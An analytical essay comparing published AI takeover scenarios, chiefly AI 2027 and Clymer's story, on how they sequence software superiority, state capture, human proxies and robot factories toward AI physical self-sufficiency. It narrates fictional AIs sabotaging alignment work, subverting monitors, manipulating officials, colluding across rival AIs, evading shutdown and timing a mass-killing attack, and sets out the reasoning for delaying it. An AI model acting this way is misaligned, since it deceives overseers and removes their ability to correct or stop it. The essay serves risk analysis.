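# How published AI takeover scenarios sequence the path to physical self-sufficiency

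## What physical self-sufficiency means and how to compare the scenarios

AI takeover scenarios are written accounts, part forecast and part fiction, of how AI systems might gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Several end with machines that need no human labour. Today's AI systems depend on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their equipment, and whoever controls those supplies can cut an AI off. A scenario with this ending therefore has to include steps that remove the dependence. The order of those steps determines whether outside intervention is still possible, meaning any act by governments, rival firms or the public that shuts the AI down, cuts it off or retakes control of it.

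In all the scenarios, AI first surpasses people at cognitive work, but the later steps differ. In AI 2027, a forecast that five writers published in April 2025, the AI captures the US government before it has many robots. In Joshua Clymer's story of February 2025 and the story of an AI called Sable, from a September 2025 book, the AI works through human helpers. Other texts place the robot factories before any takeover. In the three takeover stories, outsiders lose their last real chance to intervene while the AI still needs human workers, so the outcome depends less on how fast robots multiply than on the assumption that nobody acts in time.

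### Cotra's definition

Around the start of 2026, some commentators claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was already artificial general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, disagreed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her larger complaint was that the term had become too vague to argue about, and she proposed a different milestone.

Physical self-sufficiency is a demanding condition. The newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems plus the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, meaning until they reached hard physical limits.

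Some of the work would only keep the existing AIs running. Power equipment and buildings wear out, so robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace them. The population could also grow for a while through software alone, by training small models to imitate large ones (distillation) or by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct buildings to hold the chips and new power sources to run them. Over longer spans, the AIs would need fresh materials and energy as old sources ran short, and they would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and with rarer dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would take science far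 beyond the human frontier. She also expects such a population to train much more capable successors, but she leaves that out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal.

An AI can have all the skill it needs and still fall short of the threshold because it lacks robots. Suppose a model could run power stations through robots, but people still run them. If those people died, the model would have to build and deploy the robots in a hurry while the grid failed. Cotra counts her definition's dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. That expectation matters because getting from capability to self-sufficiency requires building mines, plants and machines, which outsiders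 have some chance of noticing.

If a misaligned AI, meaning one pursuing goals that differ from those its developers intended, killed the last human while its chips still needed human technicians, it would destroy itself too. It would therefore have to become self-sufficient before causing human extinction, but not necessarily before taking control. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could rule the world securely while people still did essential physical jobs for them, and she points out that an AI might get its infrastructure by manipulating or coercing people into building it, perhaps in secret. So she warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She thinks the concept of self-sufficiency can help people spot trouble earlier, since a near-term model that attempted a takeover would be trying to reduce its dependence on people, and observers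 could watch for signs of that.

### Counting the people an AI still needs

Complete independence from human labour is a late milestone, as Cotra acknowledges, and policymakers may care more about the stages before it. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, covers these weaker forms of self-sufficiency. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects full self-sufficiency decades later than Cotra does.

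Cotra measures self-sufficiency by degree, as the number of living humans needed to sustain the AI population. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. She wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, work out how many people could die without affecting it, and track how that changes. She argues that threat assessments depend heavily on whether the number needed is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers needs something close to a functioning economy, which would be hard to keep running against the will of every major government. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

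The skill of the human workers matters as well as their number. In the weak version that Cotra put to Lee, about a thousand unskilled people supplement millions of robots, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them. This AI-directed labour, manual work in which an AI gives people step-by-step instructions, spares the AI from having to recruit specialists.

Lee agreed in part. He thought that, if people were willing, an AI could run a society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything that humans do, though he hoped people would refuse. But he did not accept that a thousand people would be enough. Even if machines come to do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, he argued, somebody has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent. The same is true of logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling fibre-optic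 cable through crawl spaces. Across a modern economy, this remaining work would take far more than thousands of people; at one point he suggested tens of millions. He also observed that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could get by with bad robots that broke down every week, repairing or replacing them as needed. If he is right, the stage in which a few hundred captives keep an AI alive would be short or would never occur, which is a problem for any scenario that depends on it.

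He also said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs (chip factories), because so much of the work depends on knowing the quirks of particular machines. An AI directing people through earpieces could not pass on knowledge it didn't have. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. If the first reply is right, much of the automation happens before any takeover. The second assumes the AI has time to fail and try again, which it may not have in a scenario where it has just lost its human technicians.

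In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by output instead of headcount. She asks what would happen to a sector's production if people stopped working in it. Today, production in every major sector would collapse completely. Combine harvesters, for example, stand idle without farmers. In her terms, a sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce anything at all by themselves, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, as in computer chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

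Cotra applies these thresholds to both AI research and AI production, by which she means everything that goes into building and running AI, including chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment and power plants. Adequacy in AI production is the nearest match to physical self-sufficiency, since machines can then barely keep the supply chain running by themselves. She places supremacy in production "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI", in a world where every country relies on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over. She expects AI research to pass its thresholds first, and production to follow mainly as companies install AI in enough places and build enough robots and other machinery for it to operate.

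Neither way of measuring is sure to give a clear signal. Nobody would hand a whole sector to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it, so AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra also anticipates a period in which robots are everywhere, AIs do most of the research and development, and no one can tell how replaceable the few remaining humans are. A government would have to decide what to do without knowing whether it could still deprive an AI of the labour it needs.

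### Four milestones and three dates

The scenarios draw on the same four milestones and arrange them differently.

| Milestone | What it means | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Software superiority | AI outperforms the best humans at cognitive work, AI research included | All or nearly all physical work |
| State capture | AI effectively controls a government's decisions, through advice, lobbying, dependence or coercion | The same work, which the state can now order or pay for |
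| Human proxies | People do physical or legal tasks for the AI, whether knowingly, deceived, paid or coerced | The proxies, and the economy that feeds and equips them |
| Robot factories | Factories make robots that help to build more factories, mines and power plants under AI direction | A shrinking share of the work |

Only robot factories remove the dependence on human hands. State capture and human proxies still rely on people to do the work, but change whose purposes it serves. A robot economy is the growing system of mines, power plants, factories and robots, and it reaches physical self-sufficiency when it no longer needs human hands. AIs might not need to build much of it. In their debate, Cotra and Lee also considered AIs that direct humans and robots in laboratory work until they produce tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought that might take a new paradigm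 and decades of development.

The outcome of each scenario can then be described by three dates. Loss of effective control is the date after which outsiders could no longer stop the AI, whether or not they know it. Self-sufficiency is the date from which the AI and its machines could keep operating even if every human were dead. Overt takeover is the date when the AI openly attacks or displaces human authority. If control is lost before the AI is self-sufficient, the AI still depends on human work for a time, and the writer should explain why people keep doing that work.

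Some scenarios do not give all three dates. AI 2027 puts the last month in which humans plausibly could have kept control at December 2027 and the open attack in mid-2030, but it gives no date for self-sufficiency. The industrial zones that the AI manages in 2028 are not yet "truly autonomous", and in 2029 a few niche human industries still trade with the robot economy. That trade shows that human goods are useful to the robot economy, but not that it would fail without them. Self-sufficiency must come before the attack, because the attack kills nearly everyone within hours and an AI that still depended on humans would not have survived it.

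### What kind of evidence a scenario is

The writers make different claims for their scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors offer AI 2027 as their best guess and aim for predictive accuracy, while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. They wrote it one period at a time, started over after completing a first version, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They are more confident about the period through 2026, where they mostly extend existing trends. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research, they think the pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they show. The entire robot build-up comes after October 2027, by which point they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

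The year in the title was the writers' modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The medians are later because it cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades longer than expected, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates.

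Kokotajlo has some track record in forecasting AI. In August 2021 he published a scenario, rougher than AI 2027, that correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. It also predicted a number of things that did not happen. The successes he and his co-authors list concern software, trade policy and spending, not mines, factories or robots, so they lend little support to the industrial half of AI 2027.

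Clymer states that his story is not a prediction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the same of their Sable story in *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that each choice in a plot can look plausible in isolation, yet only a few choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. Suppose a story depends on ten independent choices, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With twenty choices, it is about 1 per cent.

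Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome may still be predictable because many paths lead to it, and where they can, they include several options in the story to make that point. The reasoning is sound, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the separate paths to it. Two hundred paths with a probability of 0.25% each would make the outcome 50% likely. But a separate argument is needed to establish that the other paths exist and are likely, because a story can't do that.

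Adding up the probabilities of different paths also helps only where the paths differ. If every path requires governments to leave the AI running through the months or years in which it still needs human technicians, the outcome can be no more probable than that failure to act, however many paths there are. Comparing scenarios can reveal such common requirements. A plot device that appears in only one scenario is probably dispensable, so little is lost if it turns out to be far-fetched. An assumption that all the scenarios share should be tested against outside evidence, since repeating it does not make it more probable.

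## Software superiority as the first milestone

The idea that a takeover begins with software superiority is older than AI 2027 or Clymer's story. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a takeover in four phases. First, human programmers build an AI that still depends on their help. Second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it far exceeds them. Third, it prepares in secret. Fourth, it acts openly once it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. The two newer stories keep this order and add dates, numbers and a company that funds the second phase.

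### Why software comes first

Software improves faster than anything physical because each gain can go straight into the next round of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, that a company can use a better algorithm to train its next model almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Software research also happens in data centres the company already runs, so an AI can do it without robots or new factories.

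The developer wants these software gains as much as the AI does. OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, builds its models to speed up AI research because it hopes to beat China and its American competitors. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI called U3 hides its aims, but its top priority is to become more intelligent, and its developer, OpenEye, is glad to fund that. A misaligned AI at this stage can do most of its work in the open, because a loyal one would do much the same.

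In AI 2027, the misaligned Agent-4 holds back on alignment research that might expose it, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules.

An AI might also escape and improve itself somewhere else. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's writers, explained why Agent-4 doesn't try this. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so a runaway copy would have far less hardware than the AIs it left behind, and they would overtake it. Seizing more chips would make it more likely to be noticed. Clymer's U3 does slip copies of itself onto the internet, where they gather the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip). Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain the equivalent of about ten million in 2027. U3 still does most of its heavy computation in OpenEye's data centres.

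Staying put only works if the AI can pass its goals on to its successor. Filan objected that if people find it very hard to align a superintelligence, an AI should find it hard too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably related, but he thought Agent-4 would put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. He also thought an AI might find it easier to reproduce its own goals than people would to instil different ones. He said an AI would have its strongest reason to escape if it could not align its successor. Such an AI would have to act early, while it was still far weaker than the systems in these stories, and software superiority would no longer come first.

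### AI 2027's ladder

AI 2027 divides the rise in AI capability into four milestones. The table compares the dates in the story with Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts, which assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stays fixed.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Time to the next milestone if only humans did the research | Progress multiplier |
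|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best human coder, and 5 per cent of the company's computing budget is enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher it has. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all the intellectual work of AI research, including the choice of experiments. The third milestone is an AI that outdoes the best human researcher by twice the margin between that person and the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Superintelligence requires a similar margin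 over the best professionals in every cognitive field.

The progress multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 10 by June 2027, when the company makes almost a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. Since the supply of chips keeps growing at its ordinary rate, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

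Kokotajlo and Lifland convert multipliers into dates by estimating how long people alone would need for each step, then shortening that time to account for AI doing the research. They think people would take about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. In their simulation, the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 over this step, which reduces the 19 years to about four months.

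The estimates become very uncertain for the later steps. For the last step, the supplement's 80 per cent range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the arrival of superintelligence, it runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The supplement now includes a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The story's nine-month climb is therefore a plausible choice within an enormous range, and the supplement gives it little independent support.

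### Why 300,000 copies give a fifty-fold speed-up

In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Together they have as much thinking time as 15 million people. Yet algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the company has a limited number of chips for experiments.

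Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a simpler case in which every researcher at a company suddenly works 30 times faster but the company gets no new chips. Each researcher then has one thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own working time. They estimate that this would reduce progress per working hour to about 22 per cent of its usual rate, so overall progress would be only about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22 = 6.6).

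The estimate then adds the other advantages of a superhuman AI researcher. Having 30 times as many workers triples progress, since the extra workers can design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early. Making every worker as good as the best one multiplies progress by another 2.5. The company loses perhaps half of the total because near-identical copies share the same blind spots. Overall, 900 times as much labour makes progress about 26 times as fast.

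The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The 22 per cent figure was extrapolated from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60 per cent of their speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60 per cent to 40 because frontier research depends more on computing. Another of their methods, which multiplies together the effects of the separate ways AI could help, gave a multiplier of 417, which they set aside because it seemed too high. A third method, based on a survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies, gave 24.

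Sceptics think a shortage of computing power could slow AI progress much more than this. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their argument that if better AI needs more chips, and more chips need more factories, AI and the economy might improve each other gradually over decades. The *AI 2027* team replies that clever researchers can get more out of the chips they already have. The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also require chips.

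The best reply to the sceptics is that an AI could have better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that produce useful results. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes present-day research as hit-and-miss even for researchers known for their taste, which leaves room for an AI to waste fewer runs. Lifland also relies mainly on this argument. In the newer model he described to AXRP, unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold, but five times better taste makes every unit of experimental computing worth five times as much.

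Whether taste can drive an explosion in that model depends on two numbers, β and m. β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, with each tenfold gain in software efficiency requiring 10^β times as much accumulated research. m measures how much each gain speeds up research, with a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplying the rate by 10^m. Each tenfold gain therefore takes 10^(β−m) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and m is 2, each step takes a tenth as long as the last, and progress explodes. If the values are reversed, each step takes ten times as long, and progress fades even though AI does all the work.

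Lifland's team estimates β from the history of AI progress. It estimates m from surveys of how far the best researchers surpass ordinary ones, and from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. The software-first scenarios depend on how fast AI's research taste improves as models become more capable, which is still largely a guess. Lifland said that almost nobody has publicly studied this rate.

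### Clymer's plateau

U3 climbs faster than the AIs in AI 2027, and Clymer measures its progress differently, by how quickly it completes hard research tasks compared with human experts. It starts out like a top researcher working at 10 times normal speed, and OpenEye has the equivalent of a thousand copies. Within a few weeks it finds improvements that bring it to 20 times, and a few weeks later it reaches 100. It plateaus at around 1,000 times expert speed, when further software improvements become hard to find.

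AI 2027's figure of 50 measures the progress of the whole research effort, so it is not comparable with the figure of 1,000. An AI that finishes tasks 1,000 times faster than an expert may still have to wait for its experiments to run.

Once U3's software plateaus, its lead will shrink if it waits. Other countries are approaching the same limit, and when their software is about equally good, each side's strength will depend on how many chips it has to run copies of its AI. U3 decides that working through governments and companies would be too slow, and it prepares to attack. AI 2027 also allows for diminishing returns, but its leading AI moves on to a new design and has no comparable reason to hurry.

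### What has happened since

The attack in Clymer's story begins in June 2026, a date that has passed. AI 2027 dates its first milestone to March 2027, which is still ahead, but its writers have already revised the forecast behind that date.

That forecast relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AI 2027 cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. When Lifland and Filan recorded their conversation for AXRP in 2026, the latest figure was about 14 hours. If it kept doubling every four months from early 2026, it would reach three or four working weeks by March 2027. By then, AI in the scenario completes tasks that take people years, with an 80 per cent success rate. Doubling every four months falls well short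 of that, so the doublings would have to speed up.

Lifland now puts 90 per cent of his probability on such an acceleration, up from 45 per cent in the original forecast. He reasons that an AI better than people at every task would have no limit to its horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards. This is a good reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't help predict the year. Lifland acknowledged that the curve's shape is very hard to set and that he chose it largely from his own sense of how much harder long tasks are than short ones.

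When the two spoke, METR's tests were also close to the limit of what they could measure. Filan, who worked there at the time, said that METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds up developers, because nobody wants to work without it. The progress multiplier is also defined by comparing work with and without AI, so it becomes hard for outsiders to check around the time it starts to matter.

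AI Futures Project's revised forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point. Lifland told AXRP that the earlier model mistakenly treated a doubling of researchers' productivity as a doubling of the rate of software progress, without accounting for easy discoveries running out.

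Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to 2030, though he still gave it about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median dates were 2032 for automated coding and around 2036 for superintelligence. He added that newer evidence, such as the release of Claude Opus 4.6, might make these dates a little earlier.

A later start would not change the sequence, but slower progress from automated coding to superintelligence might. Lifland's median estimate for that period is now two years, and he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. Over ten years, companies could build many robots and chip factories while the software was still improving, and governments would have much longer to respond.

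He also thinks the writers should have foreseen a closer race. They gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began in early 2024, but computing power was less concentrated than they assumed. If several companies were level, no AI could count on being the only one officials listened to. The scenarios in which robot factories come before any takeover don't need one system to have such a lead.

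### The coup that Agent-5 declines

Software superiority leaves the AI dependent on human labour and does little to speed up physical processes. Clymer's U3 thinks far faster than any biologist, but many of its laboratory experiments still take days, and waiting for them becomes its biggest bottleneck.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 is superintelligent in December 2027 but still depends on people. It could plausibly stage a coup in the confusion of the moment. But officials agreed in August to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres, and people could probably still "pull the plug" if Agent-5 acted openly. It decides against a coup and builds up its influence inside the government instead.

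The story also treats December as people's last chance to keep control. This is consistent with their still having a working off switch, if they would use it only once something alarmed them. An open coup would alarm them, but as long as Agent-5 avoids acting openly, it can make alarm unlikely because it supplies much of the evidence and advice that officials rely on. Its safety in December therefore depends on its influence over what people believe, and it has no physical protection yet if that influence fails.

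Filan asked why Agent-5 and its successor then wait until 2030 to attack. Lifland answered that they lose little by waiting and want to be extremely sure that their base is self-sufficient first. He conceded that this was "a bit of a weird combination", since the AI has to be very confident that people won't change their minds while it still doubts that it could survive without them. He said the writers had not thought much about the exact timing.

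## State capture before robot factories: AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, splits at a committee vote in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a slower, happier one. In the race ending, the AI Agent-5 decides against a coup in December 2027 because people could still switch it off. Over the next two and a half years, people build the industry that lets it operate without them.

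### From the committee vote to the attack

By October, OpenBrain's safety team has seen signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it has been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is outraged. The White House then puts the company under an Oversight Committee of executives and government officials.

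The safety team asks the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running, with quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't change its goals. At this stage Agent-4 depends on people for chips, electricity, repairs and permission to run. If two members had voted the other way, it would have lost that permission.

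In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and ensures that none appears. It also shows what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants more efficiently, designing very profitable products and winning the arms race with China. The committee grants it more freedom but keeps a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed and is trying to sabotage. Meanwhile, China's leader, frightened by a case for misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. The President turns him down because America is winning.

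By December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. It slants its advice to serve its own interests and brokers favours between politicians. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. As in October, it still runs on chips that people made, in buildings that people maintain.

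In 2028, Agent-5 warns the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons to defend against them. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese model, is also misaligned and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

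Both governments create special economic zones to arm themselves faster. In these zones, an AI acts as central planner and the usual regulations do not apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. The construction could not start without this AI-directed labour on a national scale.

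The plan is to convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories that make better robots. Some of the output goes to weapons and consumer goods, but most goes into more manufacturing capacity. If the story's growth rates are right, the special economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. They still trade with the ordinary economy, but AI 2027 expects them to need their own raw materials and energy once their combined economy is as large as the human one. By then the factories will have made huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels to supply them. Until then, the AI needs human mines and power stations as well as human builders.

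In 2029 the two countries, both now heavily armed, agree to end the build-up. At the AIs' suggestion, they replace Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. According to AI 2027, neither AI would cheat the other because the replacement gradually moves each country's hardware over to Consensus-1, which is bound to enforce the agreement and would hunt down any data centre where an old model was hiding.

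By late 2029, special economic zones have spread all over the world. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. Consensus-1 asks little of them except permission to expand, and captured governments and media make that easy to get. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, so it starts building around the places where people live. About three months later, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are too much of an impediment. In mid-2030 it launches a surprise attack that kills almost everyone, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

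### The order of the three dates

In AI 2027, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, about a year before mass robot production and about 30 months before the attack. The AIs become self-sufficient some time after the end of 2028 but before the attack, so loss of effective control comes first and overt takeover last.

The December date is the most open to dispute. Nothing physical changes at the end of the month, so people who could shut Agent-5 down in December could probably still do it in February. The date therefore reflects AI 2027's judgement about politics, which is that by January nobody with enough authority would want to shut Agent-5 down or be able to persuade the others.

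Readers who find that date too early might instead place the loss of control in late 2028, when Agent-5 has spread through the armed forces and could resist a shutdown by force. Control could still be lost well before self-sufficiency, because an AI in command of the weapons could protect data centres that human workers still supply. But people would have about another year to change their minds, during which only Agent-5's influence would protect it.

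In late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them if they chose to. AI 2027 places the loss of control about two years earlier.

### Why the factories need no hiding

In AI 2027, Agent-5 builds robot factories openly, as a matter of public policy and for reasons that officials can defend. The governments it advises give it land and exempt it from regulation, investors provide the money, and the unemployed provide the labour. It therefore doesn't need to disguise its land purchases, electricity use or payroll, as an AI building factories in secret would.

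Kokotajlo explained the reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. He expected AI companies to automate AI research first and reach superintelligence while most people were still doing their jobs much as they do today. Whatever the AI then wanted, he said, "it helps to have physical actuators", meaning robots. They would be useful for a takeover, but also for making money, mending roads and competing with China. According to his interviewer, Rodriguez, his median date for artificial general intelligence had by then moved to 2029, but he still expected the same sequence as in AI 2027.

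This overlap of motives weakens Cotra's proposed warning sign, an AI trying to reduce its dependence on people. A loyal AI working for an ambitious government would build the same zones and robots, so observers who saw that dependence falling could not tell whom the robots would eventually serve.

Kokotajlo also expects the robot economy to begin with human labour. On 80,000 Hours he described paying millions of people to work in the zones, including unskilled workers whom a superintelligence would watch through their phones and coach through each step. Companies would buy car factories or partner with them, since cars and robots probably use similar components and materials. Robots would later take over most of the work.

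Rodriguez doubted that governments and companies would move so fast. She said many profitable technologies spread slowly because of lobbying, regulation and people's reluctance to learn new tools. Kokotajlo agreed that these would slow the build-up "enormously" and said this was why it takes a whole year in the story. He and his co-authors had started from wartime examples, such as American car factories switching to aircraft production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligences could make such a change about five times faster. He argued that the wartime figures already include the usual obstacles, because people had to overcome them then too.

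That answer works only if governments feel wartime urgency, which Agent-5 helps create in the story by warning about China. Kokotajlo thinks the AI might not need to lie. He expects superintelligences to recognize, correctly, that a country without a self-replicating industrial base faces defeat by a rival that has one, and to tell the humans around them. An honest AI adviser might therefore recommend the zones too, which makes a dishonest one harder to detect.

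Kokotajlo's own war games give some reason to doubt that rivalry would decide the outcome. While preparing the story, his team had groups of about ten people play the leaders of the United States and China, the heads of AI companies, the public and the AIs themselves. He said that in probably most of these games there was strong demand for some kind of deal to limit AI. The main obstacle was that neither side could check whether the other was cheating. Real leaders may behave differently from the players, but the race ending requires the President to refuse a pause that China is eager to sign and most Americans support, and the players often wanted something similar. A treaty would still leave a reason to build, because Kokotajlo thinks the profits alone would attract investors. He thinks international regulation could slow the build-up but does not expect any.

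### Why the AI waits

Consensus-1 could attack much sooner than it does after gaining control of the weapons and factories. It waits because it loses little by delaying and its chances of success improve as its power grows.

Suppose an attack this month would succeed with a probability of 0.90 and an attack next month with a probability of 0.92. Waiting carries some risk, *h*, that people will discover the plan and retake control. The AI does better to wait if 0.92 × (1 − *h*) is greater than 0.90, which is true as long as *h* is below about 2 per cent. State capture keeps *h* low, because officials trust the AI and take its advice about whether to worry. The growing robot economy raises the chance of success. The merger of the American and Chinese AIs also favours waiting, since it leaves no rival to catch up or warn anyone.

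As success becomes nearly certain, each extra month of waiting improves the AI's odds by less. In AI 2027, the AI attacks once people have begun to obstruct further growth, so waiting finally has a downside.

The AI behaves well throughout the delay, so people grow more confident each week, and most come to believe that alignment has been solved. They are wrong to infer this from its behavior, because an AI that planned to attack in 2030 would behave just as well in 2029 as one that would never attack.

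### Would a lobbyist's skill be enough?

The whole sequence depends on Agent-5 winning over the government while the AI still needs human workers. It does this through ordinary office politics and lobbying, done extremely well. AI 2027 treats it as uncertain whether even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person to betray their country, so the scenario leaves such feats out. It claims that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist.

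Current AI may already be better than that at persuasion. The most direct evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI models and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

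| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. When they tried again, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

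The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed, sending messages of about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accuracy seemed to matter little. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

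The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

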